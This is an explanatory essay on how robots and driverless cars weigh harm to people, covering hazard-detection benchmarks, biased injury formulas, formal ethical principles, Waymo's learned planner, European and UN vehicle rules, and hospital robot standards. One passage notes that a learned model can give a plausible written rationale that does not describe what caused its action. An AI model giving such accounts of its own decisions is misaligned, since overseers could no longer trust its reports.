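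Delay is easy to measure in minutes, but a minute can be trivial for a routine delivery and fatal for a patient who is bleeding. A planner can better account for this difference by estimating what the delay will do to the patient instead of giving every minute the same weight. Much of the harm from delay can then be predicted medically. People must still judge the rest, such as the irritation of waiting for a painkiller, as they must with indignity.

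Ranking harms by priority spares designers from deciding how much of one harm equals a given amount of another. But it can also lead a planner to accept a disaster at a lower rank for a trivial gain at a higher one, as in the urgent blood delivery.

### Noticing the danger

A robot can follow a rule only if it can detect the facts the rule depends on. Grandi and colleagues assume that their robot knows when it is near the operating theatre. A real robot might lose track of its position, and the planner would then let it sound its horn beside the theatre without breaking any rule in its model.

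A machine that can recognise danger in general may still miss it in a particular room. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested twelve agents built on vision-language models, which interpret images as well as text, on household tasks with hidden hazards. In the main test, the agents caused harm in 1,224 episodes, mostly because they failed to look. In another 26.2% of the harmful episodes, the agent mentioned the hazard or the potential victim but never considered what its action would do. In 16.3%, it saw a danger and tried to work around it, but caused the harm anyway.

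Three of the models, GPT-6 Luna, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, missed the hazard while doing the task in 51% to 60% of their harmful episodes. Yet when asked to judge the risk of the same instructions, they rated more than 87% of them risky.

The agents were much better at noticing living things. They missed the hazard in 15% to 17% of harmful episodes involving a baby or a kitten, compared with 70% when the danger was something like a lit burner or medicine next to food. But an agent that noticed the baby could still miss the danger. Claude Fable 5.2, which refused more of the hazardous instructions than any other model, once put medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby". It guarded against bumping into the child but overlooked the danger that the child might swallow the medicine.

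Engineers can reduce these failures with better sensors and by making the agent inspect a room before it acts. They still have to decide how cautious the agent should be when it isn't sure what it sees. A robot that stops for every shadow will deliver little medicine, so engineers again have to set an exchange rate, in this case how much delay to accept to avoid one injury.

### Whose injuries are in the data?

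The injury formula in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner comes from US crash records and leaves out age and gender. Suppose an impact seriously injures 10% of pedestrians under 75 and 40% of those over 75, and that one in ten pedestrians in the records is over 75. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%. A car using this estimate would slightly overestimate the danger to younger pedestrians and underestimate the danger to older ones by about two-thirds. Although the formula treats everybody alike, the car would leave older pedestrians less room than they need.

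More data on older pedestrians would not fix this as long as the formula ignores age. Ethics committees have good reason to object to a car that values people differently by age, but a car can predict that an older person's bones will break more easily without valuing her life less. Whether it should estimate a stranger's age to give her more room is a moral decision that also raises questions about privacy and the consequences of a wrong estimate. For people who seldom appear in the records, such as wheelchair users, the first step is to collect more data.

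Even an accurate average can hide a lot of harm. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a harm rate as the proportion of people who do worse under one action than they would have under another. If the effects vary widely between people, this rate can be high even for the action with the better average outcome. For example, a louder medication alarm might help most residents remember their pills but terrify several who have dementia.

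Researchers usually can't measure the harm rate directly, because nobody can observe the same person under both actions. Sawant and Stensrud's imaginary trial of strong antibiotics shows only that the drugs would leave between a third and a half of patients worse off than no treatment. A larger trial wouldn't narrow that range. Researchers can sometimes narrow it by recording more about each patient or by making untestable assumptions about how a patient's outcomes with and without the drugs are related.

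### Checking a formula against its theory

Once a designer has settled what counts as harm, the formula for a moral principle may still fail to capture the principle. Limarga, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, propose testing formulas against properties that the theory behind them ought to have. They wrote formal versions of five principles:

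| Principle | Permits a plan if |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | No available plan ends better |
| Hedonism | It ends better than things began |
| No new harm | It adds no harm that another plan would have avoided |
| Remove harm | It leaves no existing harm that another plan would have removed |
| Harm avoidance | It ends with no harm that another plan would have avoided |

In one example, a fire starts on the top floor of a building full of employees. A robot can evacuate them, put out the fire or call the fire department. The employees will be injured unless the robot evacuates them first, and the damage to the building grows until somebody puts out the fire.

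If the robot measures goodness by the number of uninjured employees, hedonism forbids every plan, because nobody is hurt at the start and even a perfect evacuation can't improve on that. If injuries and fire damage count equally as harms, "no new harm" requires the robot to evacuate the employees first, while "remove harm" requires it to put out the fire first. Harm avoidance combines both requirements, so it permits no plan. Ranking safety above the building resolves the conflict, but a person has to supply the ranking.

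Limarga and colleagues checked the five principles against 15 properties, eight from moral philosophy and seven from social choice theory, which studies voting and other ways of choosing. One property, harmlessness, requires that if a plan is permitted, so is any plan that ends with the same harms or only some of them. All three harm-based principles have it, but utilitarianism and hedonism don't. Another property requires a principle to permit at least one plan whenever any plan is available. Only utilitarianism has this property, because one of the plans must be the least bad. The designer of a car that must act in every emergency could use this result to rule out the other four principles or to add a fallback.

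All five principles also treat two plans alike if they end in the same state. They therefore miss any harm that has healed by the end of the plan, as do Lindner and colleagues' definitions.

These proofs can expose a badly written formula, but they take the list of harms as given. Limarga and colleagues model each condition as either harmful or not, and leave degrees of harm for later work. Bonnemains and colleagues argue that formal models are useful partly because they make it easier to find where someone made a subjective judgement. Dennis and Fisher's smart home ruled out an evacuation during a fire at night, and the subjective judgement there was the value of −1 given to "lights on".

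## Do vehicles and hospital robots in service plan this way?

Driverless taxis now carry passengers using software that learned much of its behaviour from data. This software may contain no single number, like the −1 for "lights on", that engineers can find and question. Cars run by Waymo, a US company, have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Waymo has published a fair amount about how its cars choose a path, but its main accounts don't explain how the cars weigh harm to one person against harm to another.

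### How a Waymo car chooses a path

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large neural network with several parts. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data to detect nearby objects. A slower part interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle next to a lane that looks clear. A third part uses their output to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths for the car. The full network is too big to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller models to reproduce its behaviour.

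During training, the model drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. Another model, called the Critic, looks for bad driving in simulated and real trips. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic checks for problems ranging from safety issues and broken traffic laws to uncomfortable braking.

Rewards and penalties work much like the weights in a cost function. If the penalty for passing close to a cyclist is small and the penalty for braking hard is large, the model will learn to pass close. Neither of Waymo's posts gives the size of any penalty.

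A separate safety system then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. This works like a hard constraint and, like the constraints in earlier sections, leaves open what the car does if every path risks a collision. Waymo's posts don't describe a fallback for this case. They also don't indicate that the company uses a formula for sharing risk, a ranking of values or a principle such as double effect.

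Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports that Waymo's cars have 82% to 92% fewer crashes, depending on the type of crash, than an average human driver over the same distance in the same cities. The figures cover more than 170 million miles up to December 2025.

Overall reductions don't show who bears the remaining risk. In an invented example, human drivers injure 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians and cyclists over some distance. Two automated fleets then drive the same distance:

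| | Occupants injured | Pedestrians and cyclists injured | Reduction in injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 60 | 40 | |
| Fleet A | 11 | 7 | 82% |
| Fleet B | 2 | 16 | 82% |

Both fleets are much safer than human drivers for everyone, but fleet B protects its passengers far better than it protects people outside.

### What engineers can see in a learned planner

Some companies train a single "end-to-end" network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. Waymo argues that engineers can't easily understand how such a system makes decisions. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads the company's onboard software, adds that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument because some rivals rely on end-to-end systems, but its concern about understanding the system's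 decisions is reasonable.

Waymo's network also produces a list of objects and a description of the road, so engineers can check whether the car detected a cyclist, where it expected her to go and how much room it left her. Tsui lists written rationales among the network's outputs too, but a model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't describe what caused its action.

Engineers can't tell from any of these outputs how much of the cyclist's safety the car would give up to save its passengers 20 seconds. They could estimate this by simulating a car passing between a cyclist and an oncoming lorry, moving the lorry a little closer each time, and recording how the car divides the remaining space. Waymo's simulator would suit this test because other traffic reacts to the car, unlike in the CommonRoad scenarios that Geisslinger used. People would still have to judge whether the trade-off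 the car had learned was fair.

### What the law requires in an unavoidable crash

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving published 20 rules in 2017. They place human life above animals and property. In an unavoidable accident, they prohibit distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and offsetting one victim against another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable under the rules, but people who create a risk must not sacrifice those who had no part in it. The commission also thought that the decision in a true dilemma between one life and another depends too much on the circumstances to standardise in advance.

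Since 2021, German road traffic law has required an autonomous vehicle's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If danger to one life or another is unavoidable, the system must not weight people by personal characteristics.

The European Commission (2022) included a very similar rule in its requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. Under the same requirements, a vehicle must not put the lives of people inside it above those of people outside, and its strategy for avoiding or reducing a collision should take road users' vulnerability into account.

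These rules would exclude several research designs. Geisslinger's selfish planner, which minimised only the car's risk, would break the rule about people outside the car. Evans and colleagues' "threshold egoism" probably would too, since it protects the passengers unless someone else would suffer severe harm. Their ranking of pedestrians by age would count as weighting people by a personal characteristic. Geisslinger and colleagues' harm formula fits the rules better, because it treats the same impact as worse for a cyclist than for a driver but ignores age and gender.

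The European requirements are harder to apply to an 80-year-old pedestrian, because her age makes her more vulnerable but is also a personal characteristic. The ban on weighting people by personal characteristics applies only when a risk to life is unavoidable. A car could therefore probably leave her extra room in ordinary driving because of her age, but it might have to ignore her age in the last second before a crash.

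The requirements also don't specify how to count people. In Evans and colleagues' test case, adding up harm by vehicle sends the car into a wall, while adding it up by person sends the car into a pedestrian. A manufacturer could defend either method without referring to anyone's age or putting the passengers first.

An expert group had already given broader advice in the European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), whose 20 recommendations cover privacy, explainability and responsibility as well as road safety and fairness. The group recommended that no category of road user should face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving, and that designers should try to reduce existing inequalities in vulnerability.

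Regulators could use crash records to check the recommendation about categories of road user, without understanding how a learned planner works. Both fleets in the invented example would pass, because their injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, 7 and 16, are both below 40. Fleet B would do badly on inequality, because pedestrians and cyclists' share of injuries would rise from 40% to 89%.

To get European approval, manufacturers must explain their vehicles' control strategies to the authorities. They can keep the detailed analysis of how a vehicle avoids hazards confidential, but inspectors may examine it at the company's premises. An inspector might therefore learn how a car weighs harm to different people without the public finding out.

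### Moral choices in the braking figures

Some trade-offs between people appear in the European rules as engineering values. One formula determines when a vehicle must avoid hitting somebody who moves into its lane:

```
minimum time = v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2
```

v is the speed at which the vehicle is closing on the other road user, and β is the vehicle's braking deceleration, as assumed in the rules. The reaction time, ρ, is 0.1 seconds, and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. The vehicle must avoid any collision that is at least the minimum time away when the other road user cuts in, provided that the road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

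The assumed braking depends on who is on board and who is in front. The table gives the results for a closing speed of 60 km/h. The figure in the last row comes from putting the regulation's values into the formula.

| Situation | Assumed braking (m/s²) | Minimum time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers wear seat belts | 6 | 1.64 |
| Passengers are standing, another vehicle cuts in | 2.4 | 3.63 |
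| Passengers are standing, a pedestrian or cyclist moves in | 6 | 1.55 |

Hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor. When another vehicle cuts in, the rules assume that an automated bus will brake gently, and don't require it to avoid a collision that only harder braking could prevent. For a pedestrian or cyclist, they assume braking two and a half times as hard, despite the danger to passengers. That seems sensible, since a pedestrian lacks the protection a car gives its occupants, but choosing a value for β is still a moral judgement about who should bear a risk.

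The European Commission also suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours, as a possible safety target for introducing these vehicles, though manufacturers may use other measures. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would cause one death in just under three years.

This target limits only average risk, so a car could meet it and still occasionally overtake very dangerously. It also counts every death equally, so it wouldn't show whether most of the victims were outside the vehicle.

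A stricter rule applies to cars that park themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires them to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in their path. An absolute ban like Weld and Etzioni's is much more practical here than on a motorway, because the cars operate only in parking areas and may not exceed 30 km/h. But the manufacturer specifies the smallest vulnerable road user that its system can detect and react to, and several of the standard collision tests use an object of that size. If the specified size is too large, a car could pass those tests and still fail to detect a crawling child.

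### Rules based on a competent driver

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a technical regulation that countries can incorporate into their own law, and UN Regulation 185, which is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. A United Nations notice (2026) gave countries six months to object to Regulation 185, and that period had not ended by early December 2026.

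Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) describe rules that rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on a safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of vehicles in use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver.

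Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar comparison, calling for safety principles that would make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. China's science ministry issued ethics guidelines for research on driving automation in 2025, and they put people and safety first.

Comparing a vehicle with a good driver is useful for deciding whether it is safe enough overall. The comparison helps much less with deciding how to divide risk among people, because driving tests don't cover choices such as whether to hit a wall to spare a pedestrian. Two manufacturers could both build cars that are safer than a competent driver but divide the remaining risk quite differently.

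Rules also have to define whose harm counts. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) links Waymo's decision to publish more about its software to several incidents in which pets died. In May 2026, UN experts considered a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to include animals in the definition of "other road user". The draft already listed animal behaviours that a vehicle should handle, but some experts asked whether the new definition would make vehicles respond to insects. The experts agreed to discuss the proposal further.

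### What hospital robots do instead

A delivery robot moving at walking pace can stop before it hits anyone, unlike a car at 54 km/h. Aethon's TUG, a commercial robot that carries medicines, meals and linen, follows routes on a stored map. When its sensors detect a person or object in the way, it slows, stops or steers around them, and people can help it remotely if it gets stuck. The TUG is a good example of what Moor calls an implicit ethical agent.

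Grandi and colleagues worked out their corridor robot on paper, and Kungurtsev and colleagues tested theirs in simulation, so neither project is evidence that delivery robots on hospital wards weigh harm when they plan.

Stopping can also cause harm by blocking a patient's way to surgery or delaying urgent blood. A hospital can deal with this without an ethical planner, by giving urgent blood to a porter and choosing the robot's routes and waiting places carefully.

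Safety standards take the same practical approach, and a robot can meet one without any model of why an injury is bad. ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots but not medical ones, requires designers to identify hazards, remove them where possible, add protection against those that remain and warn users about any risk still left. A wrong autonomous decision counts as one of these hazards.

The British standard BS 8611 extends risk assessment beyond collisions to ethical harm, which it defines broadly as anything likely to damage psychological, social or environmental wellbeing. Examples include deceiving a patient, invading her privacy or making her too dependent on a robot. Assessors consider how likely and how severe each harm would be, then look for ways to reduce it.

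McGinn, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, applied the BS 8611 standard to a robot that a European hospital was introducing in its radiology department. They began with an "ethics canvas", a structured exercise for working out how a technology will affect different groups. They identified 49 likely effects on the people involved and 11 ways failure or misuse could affect the service, and proposed eight measures in response. They then used BS 8611 to identify nine risks they considered very likely to occur, and proposed eight more measures.

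The researchers found that the two methods complemented each other. The canvas encouraged people to think critically from their own point of view, while the standard gave a broader and more objective check. The numbers show that the process can find problems a planning model might omit, but they don't show how much harm the 16 measures prevented.

This kind of assessment also handles disagreement differently from a planner. If staff worry that a robot will frighten patients, the hospital can run it when the room is empty, and nobody has to decide how many frightened patients equal one infection. But the assessment happens before the robot starts work, so the robot needs a sensor and a simple rule to respond to a patient who walks in unexpectedly.

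### Do these machines need moral reasoning?

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argue that the possibility of harm is a reason to make a robot safe, not a reason to give it moral reasoning. A lift door can injure someone, but it needs a reliable sensor rather than an understanding of why injuring people is wrong. They also reject other common reasons for building moral machines, such as winning public trust or producing better moral reasoners than humans. They conclude that companies should not develop such machines commercially until someone offers better reasons.

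Their argument applies well to the delivery robot. A robot that reliably stops for people is more useful in a corridor than one that can distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect but sometimes fails to detect a wheelchair. Simple rules are also easier to test, and they make it clearer that the manufacturer and the hospital are responsible for what the robot does.

The argument is less convincing for machines that must choose between risks. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that planning a vehicle's path distributes risk among road users, at least implicitly. Engineers who are told only to make the car safe still don't know whom to make it safer for. A medication robot must also choose between risks, because reporting a missed dose and not reporting it can both harm the patient.

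This reply shows that the design involves a moral choice, but not that the machine has to reason about it. The people who wrote the European braking rules decided how much risk standing passengers should bear to protect a pedestrian, and the bus only has to brake. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept this and still say that people should make the moral decisions in advance.

Cases that nobody settled in advance are harder. A hospital robot can often stop and call a nurse, who can ask the patient what she wants. A car half a second from a collision can't wait for an answer, so its software needs a way to choose even in situations its designers never considered. That is a good reason to have a general rule that people can examine and test beforehand, whether or not anyone calls it moral reasoning.
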